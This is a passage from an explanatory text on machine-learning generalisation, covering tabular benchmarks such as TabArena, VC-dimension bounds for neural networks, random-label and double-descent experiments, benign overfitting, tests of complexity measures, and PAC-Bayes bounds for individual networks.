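The data in Holte's and Webb's experiments were tabular, with a row for each example and a column for each attribute. Gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the sum of the earlier trees, have long been among the best learners for such data. Pretrained networks called tabular foundation models have since joined them. The best known, TabPFN, is pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. For a new task, it takes the labelled examples as input and predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights.

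*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including linear models and nearest neighbours as simple baselines, on 51 datasets. Boosted trees still performed well, but neural networks matched or beat them after tuning and ensembling (combining several versions of a model). Foundation models clearly performed best on small datasets, even without tuning.

TabArena ranks models by Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses on individual datasets. A 200-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 76%. In May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) reported that its strongest version led every model outside the TabPFN family by over 200 points. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), there were no simple linear models in the top ten, which consisted entirely of foundation models with default settings and automated systems that tune and combine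 many models.

Foundation models first took the lead on small datasets, even though VC theory gives the strongest reason to restrict the class there. These models can output many different rules, so their advantage is better described as a preferential bias than an exclusive one. They acquire this bias from synthetic datasets before they are given any real data. Baxter proposed something similar, a learner that acquires its bias from many related tasks. A linear model, by contrast, has the same restriction for every task, whether or not it suits the data.

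The ratings do not show how much less accurate a simple model is. A model that wins on every dataset by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same rating as one that wins by ten points. By this measure, C4 would have beaten 1R overwhelmingly in Holte's study, winning on all 16 datasets, even though the difference was at most 2.6 points on half of them.

A second benchmark, *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tested boosted trees, neural networks and a version of TabPFN on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant family. It used default settings throughout, included no linear model, and ran TabPFN on only 1,815 of the datasets because that version was designed for at most 10,000 examples and 500 attributes.

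### How the choice of datasets and tuning affects the results

Earlier comparisons of boosted trees and neural networks reached opposite conclusions. Jiang and colleagues point out that these comparisons used different and often small collections of datasets, in one case only five. A collection can favour simple or complex learners depending on how its datasets were chosen.

Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables made from images, datasets without a real prediction task, and datasets whose labels came from a formula. Of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark, 13 met their criteria. They also found that benchmarks often used the same name for versions of a dataset with different attributes or targets, which made many comparisons between studies invalid.

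Some of these faults affect comparisons between simple and complex learners. Labels generated by a formula contain no noise, which removes one of the main risks of a flexible learner, that it will fit the noise. A column that leaks the answer can make a one-attribute rule look excellent.

Reasonable rules for selecting datasets also affect these comparisons. Jiang and colleagues kept a dataset only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on it, where 1 is perfect. This removes tasks that are hopeless or wrongly labelled, but also tasks that are easy for every model, such as Holte's mushroom data, on which 1R was right 98.4% of the time. TabArena requires at least 500 training examples, and 12 of Holte's 16 datasets have fewer than 500 examples in total. Holte's finding and the modern rankings therefore come from largely different kinds of data.

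Even a collection of natural problems is not a random sample. Webb notes that people design learning tasks so that the available learners can capture how the attributes relate to the labels. Someone who expects to use decision trees will record attributes that are useful for splitting the data.

If a study tunes one model carefully and leaves the others at their default settings, its results partly measure the effort spent on each model. To avoid this, TabArena tries the default settings and 200 random alternatives for every tunable model, and selects among them by cross-validation within the training data.

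Selection also favours lucky versions of a model. Suppose 200 versions all have a true error of 20%, and we measure each on its own set of 1,000 examples. The measured errors will typically differ from 20% by about 1.3 percentage points, and the lowest will be around 16.5% on average. Versions tested on the same examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the lowest measured error is still too low. This is the lucky archer problem, with model settings in place of rules. Erickson and colleagues avoid it by measuring the final error on examples not used for selection.

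## Experiments with neural networks that can fit any labels

Foundation models, which lead the recent tabular rankings, are large neural networks, and the VC dimension gives almost no guarantee of how well such networks generalise. They often have more weights than training examples and can fit any labels, yet they may still predict well.

### The VC dimension of a neural network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

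Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a piecewise linear network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most the order of WL log W. Some networks of that size reach the order of WL log(W/L), which is nearly the same unless L is almost as large as W. If the units output only 0 or 1, the VC dimension is at most of the order of W log W, however many layers there are.

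Depth matters for ReLU networks because later layers can extract many labels from a single weight, much as one real number encodes many labels in the class of sine waves. In the proof, each point stands for a cell in a table, and one weight for each row stores that row's labels as binary digits. The first layer selects the weight for the right row, and the other layers read its digits until they reach the right column. For a table of 1,000 rows and 10 columns, 53 layers and 1,322 weights can produce any labelling of all 10,000 cells. Training is unlikely to find weights like these, but the VC dimension takes into account every rule the network can express.

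Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on 50,000 images. For noisy labels, the VC bound on the generalisation gap is of the order of √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training examples. Even if we take d to be only the number of weights W, leaving out the depth, the logarithm and all the constants, the bound is √(1,649,402/50,000) = 5.7, or 570 percentage points. The bound is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100 points. Bringing it down to 10 points would take about 165 million images, and including the factor log W would raise that to over two billion.

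Some networks of that size do have a VC dimension this large. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + D weights can fit any labels on any n different inputs of D numbers each. D of the weights define a direction along which the inputs all have different positions. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just below one input's position and outputs zero for every earlier input. We can therefore set the n output weights in order, each correcting the output at its own input without changing the output at earlier ones. With 1,649,402 weights, such a network can fit any labels on 823,525 images of 2,352 numbers each.

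### Training on random labels

Even if a network can express every labelling, training may not find the right weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on labels drawn at random.

Two of the architectures, small versions of Inception and Alexnet, were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two were fully connected, with 512 units in each hidden layer. The table shows how well all four did with and without regularisers, which are techniques that discourage overfitting. The regularisers were weight decay and, for the convolutional networks, training on randomly cropped images.

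| Network | Weights | Test error, regularisers on | Test error, regularisers off | Training error on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 11.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 18.8% | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 46.7% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.6% | 49.5% | 0.7% |

Without regularisers, all four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly. They also fitted random labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only modestly longer training. After training on random labels, their test error was about 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

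Zhang and colleagues also replaced each label by a random class with probability p, and increased p in steps from 0 to 1. The Inception network fitted the training set perfectly at every step, while its test error rose steadily towards 90%. So it learned whatever pattern remained in the labels and memorised the rest. It could even fit images made of random pixels.

The results were similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. With the true labels, its test error was 22% with all regularisers and 40% with none, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Regularisation therefore helps substantially, but networks generalise without it. It also did not usually prevent memorisation, although Alexnet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels on CIFAR-10.

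These experiments show that the capacity of the class does not explain the small gap between training and test error. The Inception network had a gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. The class, its VC dimension, the number of images and the training method were the same both times. A bound that depends only on these must allow a gap of 90 points, so it cannot explain the gap of 14. Rademacher complexity is close to 1 here, so it cannot explain the smaller gap either.

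The experiments are consistent with the VC theorem. The theorem guarantees a small generalisation gap for every distribution once there are enough examples, and 50,000 are far too few for a VC dimension in the millions. Without enough examples the guarantee does not apply, but the theorem does not predict a large gap on any particular distribution either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a learner needs a class of finite capacity to have a guarantee for all distributions, though it can generalise without that guarantee.

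More data would not make bounds of this kind useful for learners that fit noise. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, even the best rule disagrees with 20% of new labels. A learner with no training errors therefore has a gap of at least 20 percentage points between training and test error, however many examples it receives.

### Double descent

In the usual account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as the hypothesis class grows, falling while the approximation error shrinks and then rising as the estimation error comes to dominate. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended this curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. As the number of parameters increased, test error rose to a peak at the threshold and then fell again, typically to below the lowest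 point of the U. The paper named this pattern double descent.

Their clearest example used 10,000 handwritten digits and a model that computes N random wave-shaped features of each image and learns a weight for each. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model classified digits no better than guessing. In a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs for each image.

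Belkin and colleagues inferred that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, in which case the U-shaped curve would still describe many networks of the time. The random-label experiment suggests a lower threshold, since the Inception network fitted 95% of ImageNet's random labels with only about 24 million weights. A classifier only has to give the labelled class the highest score, which is easier than matching a thousand outputs exactly.

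A linear model shows why the peak falls at the threshold. Suppose there are n examples with p independent inputs of equal variance, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². When p is less than n − 1, ordinary least squares has an average extra error due to noise of

σ² · p/(n − p − 1).

When p is greater than n + 1, many weight settings fit the data exactly. If the learner picks the one with the smallest norm, the extra error is

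σ² · n/(p − n − 1).

For 100 examples, this is about σ² with 50 inputs, 10σ² with 90 and 98σ² with 98. Past the threshold it falls from 100σ² with 102 inputs to 11σ² with 110, σ² with 200 and 0.1σ² with 1,100. Near the threshold there is essentially only one way to fit the data, and it may need very large weights to match every noisy label. With more inputs, the learner has more ways to fit the data and can choose one with small weights.

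Belkin and colleagues give the same explanation for their results with random features, where the norm of the weights also peaked at the threshold. They fitted a curve to ten points using 40 random ReLU features, and another using 4,000. The larger model had a weight norm of 159, compared with 695 for the smaller one, and its curve was visibly smoother.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern networks and along other axes. They varied the width of a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels made wrong. Test error again peaked where the network could only just fit the training set. To describe where the peak falls, they defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. They conjecture that added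 complexity can make test error worse only when this number is close to the number of training examples.

Unlike the VC dimension, effective model complexity depends on the data and on how long training lasts. As a result, a single large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during training, as the network passes through the threshold. More training data can also increase test error. In a German-to-English translation task, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak in test error to their size.

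Label noise sharpens the peak and moves it towards larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau around the threshold, and it grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports no double descent in a network learning to tell the digit 3 from the digit 5 until 20% of the training labels were wrong. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no double descent over the course of training on CIFAR-10 when less than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong.

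However, test error on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, peaks without added noise. This dataset was left out of the 2021 experiments because its own labels are much noisier than those of CIFAR-10, which could account for the peak. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) attributes the peak to the complexity of the dataset instead. The two explanations are hard to separate because a pattern that the model cannot express affects the fit much as noise does. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this can cause a peak in linear models even when the labels are noiseless.

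The VC dimension of a network grows with its width on both sides of the threshold, so a bound based on it keeps rising even where the test error falls. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers have derived the test error curve rigorously for models such as linear regression and kernel methods, but there is still no complete theory for deep networks.

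### When fitting noise does little harm

Double descent shows that a model past the interpolation threshold can have lower error than a smaller one, but not that its error is close to the best possible. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule.

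Suppose each input has ten important components with variance 1 and a million minor components with variance 0.00001 each, so the minor ones have a total variance of 10. The label depends only on the important components, plus noise with standard deviation σ. The learner receives 1,000 examples and chooses the smallest weights that fit them exactly.

The minor components of different examples are nearly orthogonal. The minor part of an example has a squared length of about 10, while its inner product with the minor part of any other example is only about 0.01. The learner can therefore fit the noise in one label by adding a small multiple of that example's minor part to the weights, which hardly changes its other predictions. On a new input, each of these 1,000 additions contributes about 0.001σ with a random sign, so their total is typically about 0.03σ, or 0.001σ² when squared.

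The learner must also estimate ten important weights from 1,000 noisy examples, which costs about 0.01σ². The total cost of the noise is then about 1% of its variance. In general, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the cost is, up to constant factors,

σ² (k/n + n/R).

Here k is the number of important directions and n is the number of examples. R is the effective number of minor directions, defined as the square of their total variance divided by the sum of their squared variances. In the example, R is a million. The formula applies if the total variance of the minor directions is large enough, relative to the largest variance among them, for these directions to absorb the noise in n labels.

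Changing the example shows when fitting noise does harm.

- With 2,000 minor components instead of a million, the fitted noise would cost about as much as the noise itself.
- If each of the million had a variance of 0.001, their total variance would be 1,000. The minor components would then absorb part of the real pattern, and the learner would shrink the important weights by about half.
- If the variances fell off like 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, no large group of roughly equal minor directions would exist. The cost would stay at a fixed share of σ², however many examples there were.

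If the distribution stays fixed as n grows, and the kth variance declines like a power of k with a logarithmic factor, overfitting is benign only if the variances fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions for benign overfitting are much easier to meet if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. They also depend on which norm the learner minimises. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for some norms other than the Euclidean norm, Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different results.

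Overfitting in real networks is usually worse than benign. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learners by how their error changes as the number of examples grows without limit. The error approaches the best possible value if overfitting is benign, levels off above that value if it is tempered, and becomes as bad as guessing if it is catastrophic. The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and a model exactly at the double descent peak is catastrophic.

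In one experiment, a wide residual network was trained to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, with some of the training labels flipped. When the network fitted all its labels, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the harm remained as the training set grew. Networks whose training was stopped early were benign. Most proofs of benign overfitting assume more dimensions than examples, but a real task has a fixed number of dimensions while the data can keep growing.

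Part of the damage from fitting wrong labels is local, since large networks in the 2022 experiments on smooth interpolation confidently predicted the wrong label near a mislabelled training image. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that overfitting is tempered for deep networks with two-valued weights, both for the smallest network that fits the data and for a network drawn at random from those that fit it.

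### Whether a learner needs to exclude anything

Wilson argues that the same behaviour appears in any flexible model biased towards simple solutions, not only in neural networks. His example is a high-degree polynomial trained with a penalty on the coefficient of x^j that grows with j. If the penalty is 2^j times the squared coefficient, for instance, a coefficient of 1 incurs a penalty of 2 on x and 32,768 on x^15. The model therefore uses high powers only when fitting the data requires them.

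A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty fitted simple and complex patterns reasonably well, and could also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degree 2 and degree 15. The penalised one matched or beat both on three targets of different complexity, at every sample size. He also reproduced the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, which favours smooth functions but rules out hardly any. It fitted all the training labels, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of altered labels rose.

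Wilson takes these results as support for his view that restricting the hypothesis space is unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The models exclude almost nothing and still don't overfit badly. But the penalty suits targets that low powers can describe, and it could reduce accuracy on others, as pruning did in Schaffer's parity experiments.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a different step, using simplicity as an explanation. The VC theorem concerns the simplicity of classes, but in the new explanations an individual model counts as simple because it has a low norm, is smooth or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any of these properties to generalisation without an added assumption about the problem.

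Zhang and colleagues found a case where a lower norm did not mean a lower test error. They fitted handwritten digits exactly with a kernel method, which picks the solution with the smallest norm. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

Wilson answers with the countable-hypothesis bound, which does apply to single models. He cites one such bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound depends on a prior, and is tight only if that prior gives high probability to models that fit the data.

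Both are right about the bound, but neither the bound nor calling the networks simple explains why networks trained on photographs are compressible. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Robert Batterman and James Woodward that photographs have special statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. This would explain the networks' success on images without assuming that simple rules are better everywhere.

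### Whether training reaches only part of the class

A third explanation is that training excludes functions that the network could represent. Perhaps, as Vapnik conjectured, gradient descent can reach only a small part of the class, so its effective capacity is low.

The random-label experiment counts heavily against a simple version of this view. If training can fit even half of all the yes-or-no labellings of 50,000 images, then by the Sauer-Shelah lemma the set of rules it can reach has a VC dimension of at least 25,000. Even without constants, the bound on the gap between training and test error is then at least √(25,000/50,000), or 71 percentage points. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, if the reachable rules formed a simple class, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels.

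A weaker version of the classical account still holds. Haussler's numerical bias counts the rules that a learner reaches on targets of a given kind, and a network may reach far fewer on natural images than on random labels. But this count depends on the labels, so nobody can work it out from the architecture before seeing the data. Early stopping more directly limits the rules a network reaches. The classical theory's prediction holds up well there, since noise did no lasting harm to the early-stopped networks of Mallinar and colleagues.

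Other researchers try to keep the U-shaped curve by measuring complexity differently. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that double descent in methods such as trees and linear regression becomes a U-shaped curve if the horizontal axis shows the effective number of parameters. The 2024 paper on the telescoping lens extends this approach to neural networks. It finds that past the interpolation threshold, the effective number of parameters on new inputs diverges from the number on the training inputs as the test error falls.

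Wilson doubts that the training method matters much. He cites experiments by Jonas Geiping and colleagues in which gradient descent on the whole training set did nearly as well as the usual version, which uses small random batches. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until some fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If he is right, most weight settings that fit the data generalise well, and the preference for such settings comes from the architecture.

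Wilson's explanation is that good solutions lie in flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the fit, and that these regions take up a larger share of the weight space in larger networks. He measures flatness by the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where each λᵢ is how sharply the training error curves in one direction around the solution. Guyon and colleagues used the same formula for the capacity of their digit classifiers. In Wilson's ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-100, this effective dimensionality rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell together with the test error.

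### What the architecture contributes

The random-label table contains strong evidence that a built-in restriction can improve generalisation. When trained on the true labels without regularisers, the Inception network had a test error of 14.3%, and the fully connected network with three hidden layers had 47.6%. The two networks have similar numbers of weights, and both fitted every random label. The Inception network is restricted to applying the same small filters across the image, while the fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

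The restriction therefore helped because of which rules it removed, not because it made the class too small to overfit. In Utgoff's terms the bias was still very weak, but it suited photographs, where moving an object does not change what it is. The VC dimension measures how strong a bias is, not whether it suits the problem, so it misses most of this difference.

A soft version of the same restriction may work just as well. Wilson cites networks that he and two colleagues built in 2021, which are biased towards solutions with a given symmetry but can depart from it. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, these networks matched networks with the symmetry built in. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, they did significantly better. The designers still had to know which symmetry to favour. A hard restriction is a reasonable choice when the symmetry is exact,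 since the soft version performs no better.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed networks' preference for simple functions to see when it helps. Earlier work had traced this preference to the ReLU, so they had a program design new activation functions for each task, each a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by adding up how much its output rose and fell along straight lines between pairs of training examples.

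For classifying images, the functions the program found were only slightly better than the ReLU. When it started from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant that is already in wide use. When the same networks had to predict the class as a number, so that an image of a 7 should give an output of 7, those with the new functions were clearly more accurate than those with the ReLU, and also more complex.

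On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary fully connected networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees. A tree can change its answer abruptly at a threshold in one column, which suits columns such as the day of the week, where neighbouring values may have very different effects. ReLU networks tend to smooth over such jumps. With activation functions designed for each dataset, the networks caught up with the trees, and with a separate learned function for each input column they sometimes overtook them. On some datasets the simplest networks did best and the ReLU was nearly as good as any other activation function, while on others the more complex networks gained the most.

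## Tests of complexity measures across thousands of trained networks

A large network's test error often falls as its VC dimension grows, so another measure, such as weight size or margin width, might predict it better. Researchers have tested dozens of these complexity measures on thousands of trained networks, and have also calculated guarantees for individual networks.

### Ranking networks by one number

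Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and varied seven settings: depth, width, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser (the version of gradient descent), batch size (the number of images per training step) and dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random). Three values for each setting gave 3^7 = 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total above 10,000.

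Jiang and colleagues trained every network to the same low training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in test error. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so the generalisation gap was almost the same as the test error. The team then calculated about 40 measures for each network without using any test images.

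They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of networks. τ is the share of pairs in which the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which that network has the smaller gap. A τ of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

The measure based on the VC dimension had a τ of −0.251. About 11% of pairs tied on it because the two networks had the same depth and width. The measure ranked roughly 32% of pairs correctly and 57% the wrong way round, so the network with more capacity usually generalised better.

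A measure can have a high τ just by tracking one setting. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, and at random otherwise, would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over the seven settings. This average, Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth-only measure. For the VC measure, τ was −0.909 when only depth varied, −0.171 when only width varied, and zero for the other five settings, which do not affect the VC dimension, so Ψ is −0.154.

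| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
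| True gap with random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound combines the margin with the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, then sums these products over all paths. Sharpness is high if a small change to the weights in the worst direction raises the training error to 10%.

Measures of the size of the weights, which bounds use in place of the VC dimension, gave mixed results. The spectral bound did worse than the VC dimension, and the path norm did fairly well. One problem was that more dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased several of the norms. Sharpness did best, with a higher Ψ than Jiang and colleagues got by adding noise of about two percentage points to the true gap.

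### Correlation and cause

A measure can predict the generalisation gap without affecting it, because a setting may reduce both separately. To distinguish this from a setting that reduces the gap by lowering the measure, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much the measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when some of the settings are already known. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is the lowest value found when up to two settings are known.

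The VC dimension necessarily scored 0 because the depth and width of these networks determine it. Sharpness had the highest score, 0.054, about the same as the true generalisation gap with five points of noise added. The spectral bound scored 0.036 despite its negative correlation, because a ranking that is reliably backwards is still informative. Jiang and colleagues call the method a small step towards establishing causes. It cannot hold all seven settings fixed, because then nothing would vary.

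*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a measure that predicts error without causing it. A support vector machine finds its wide margin by choosing the shortest weight vector that separates the training examples with outputs of at least 1 in size, and a bound on the error follows from that length. Doubling every weight after training makes the bound worse but changes no predictions. The data and the training method together produce both the short vector and the low error.

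The same example shows that the best explanation can depend on the situation. If examples greatly outnumber dimensions, the VC dimension alone explains the classifier's low error. If the error stays low as the number of dimensions grows, the VC dimension cannot explain it, but the margin may.

The same intervention is possible in large networks. Zhang and Louis (2025) prove in *Position* that, for many modern architectures, a steadily rising learning rate with adjusted weight decay produces exactly the same predictions at every step as an ordinary schedule, but makes the weights much larger. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then rises by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same.

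Ordinary changes to training can have a similar effect. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on small pictures of clothing. With one optimiser, the path norm was around 100,000 for the smallest training sets. Switching to the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate lowered it to about 0.1, and cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000 again. The test error barely changed. Measures that count parameters avoided this problem only because they do not depend on the training method.

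### Predictions that must hold every time

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to judging measures by averages, because a theory of generalisation should not fail badly in any of the situations it covers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared pairs of setups that differed only in depth, width, learning rate, training set size or dataset. They trained ten networks per setup from different random starts, which gave 100 comparisons per pair. They scored each measure by its error rate on the pair where it did worst.

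Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 complexity measures in about 1.6 million comparisons. Every measure had at least one pair of setups where it predicted the wrong direction all 100 times. This standard is harsh, since one bad pair among thousands is enough for a measure to fail, and they use it to find where each measure fails.

- Training set size was the easiest change to predict. Even so, some measures that multiply the norms of the layers grew with more data in small networks, although the error fell.
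- Depth was difficult for all of them. A measure related to sharpness did well when networks went from three layers to four, but failed completely from four to five.
- Width hardly mattered. Of 4,000 pairs that differed in width, only 328 had a difference in error that clearly exceeded random variation, and every measure got nearly all the comparisons wrong for some of those pairs.
- Norm-based measures did better than others when the learning rate changed.

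The averages in the two studies partly agree. In both, the path norm and measures related to sharpness did well, and spectral measures did poorly. But on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance, while Jiang and colleagues had found several. One possible reason is that most of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' study used dropout. A correlation measured on one collection of networks may not hold for another.

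### Why no measure can always be accurate

Better formulas cannot remove all of these failures. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied estimates of the true error that use only the hypothesis class, the learned rule and the training set. They proved that if the class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such estimate can be accurate to within about 1/8 for every learner and every target.

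Suppose the class shatters d equally likely points and the learned rule h fits all the examples. If the learner always outputs h whenever h fits the examples, and h is the target, the true error is zero. If the learner instead picked h at random from the many rules that fit, h is wrong on about half of the unseen points, which is at least a quarter of all points. The rule and the sample are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error computed from them alone is also the same, and it must be wrong by at least 1/8 in one case.

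This is the no-free-lunch argument applied to estimating the error instead of reducing it. The VC dimension gives the sample size below which an accurate estimate needs further assumptions. If an estimate is accurate whenever the target is the rule the learner favours, it is inaccurate for about half of the combinations of target and randomly chosen consistent learner.

A formula can also take the learning algorithm into account, which sometimes helps. For example, if the algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same rule, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues show that when an algorithm learns some targets well, its error is often hard to estimate. Their example is an algorithm that favours certain parity functions, which output yes when an odd number of chosen bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all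 inputs, so the learned function has an error of either 0 or 1/2. With fewer examples than bits, a sample that fits a favoured function also fits others. The algorithm outputs the favoured function whichever one produced the labels, so any estimate of its error is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of these cases.

Gastpar and colleagues recommend specifying which distributions or algorithms a new bound is meant for. They acknowledge that others may dispute how far the theorem applies to published bounds, or whether a bound needs to be tight everywhere. A bound that is not tight everywhere may still be tight for a particular network, and calculating the bound shows whether it is.

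### Calculating a guarantee for one network

The countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how short a description we can give of the learned model. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) uses this to calculate a generalisation guarantee for a practical image network.

1. Train the network. They trained a small MobileNet, which takes up 5.93 MiB, on the roughly 1.28 million training images of ImageNet.

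2. Compress it. They set 67% of the weights to zero and rounded the others to a short list of shared values. The network with the zeroed weights still classified 60% of validation images correctly.

3. Count the bits. The positions and values of the remaining weights took up 452 KiB. Adding slight random noise to the weights hardly affected the predictions, so some of the stored detail was unnecessary. The PAC-Bayes calculation deducts 102 KiB for this, which leaves 350 KiB, or about 2.87 million bits.

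4. Substitute in the bound. Multiplying the bits by ln 2 and dividing by the number of images gives c = 1.55. The noisy network's training error was r = 0.35.

The simple formula, r + √(c/2), gives 123%, which is vacuous. Zhou and colleagues used a sharper bound by Olivier Catoni. Apart from small terms, it is

true error ≤ (1 − e^(−γr − c)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

where γ can be any positive number. With γ = 4, this gives 0.948/0.982, or 96.5%. Guessing has an error of 99.9%, so the guarantee has some content, but it is far above the 40% error on validation images.

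Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. The networks were trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from a trained network, they replaced each weight with a range of values and adjusted the ranges to make a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. For a network with 471,000 weights, the bound was 16.1%, and the error of the randomised network was 3.4%. The best known upper limit on its VC dimension was 26 million, for which √(d/m) is about 22, or 2,200 percentage points. The PAC-Bayes bound stayed at or below 22.3% for networks with up to 2.4 million weights, but it was vacuous for random labels.

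Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, reduced the number of bits much further. They trained networks by adjusting only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights, and then rounded those numbers. This cut the description of an MNIST network from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB. The table compares the bounds with results on held-out images. Lotfi and colleagues' held-out figures are upper limits on the error, which they calculated by training on one part of the data and applying the bound to the rest.

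| Source | Dataset | Guessing | Bound on error | Held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | about 50% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | about 40% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | at most 1.4% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | at most 10.1% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | at most 16.6% |
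| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | at most 44.4% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | at most 40.9% |

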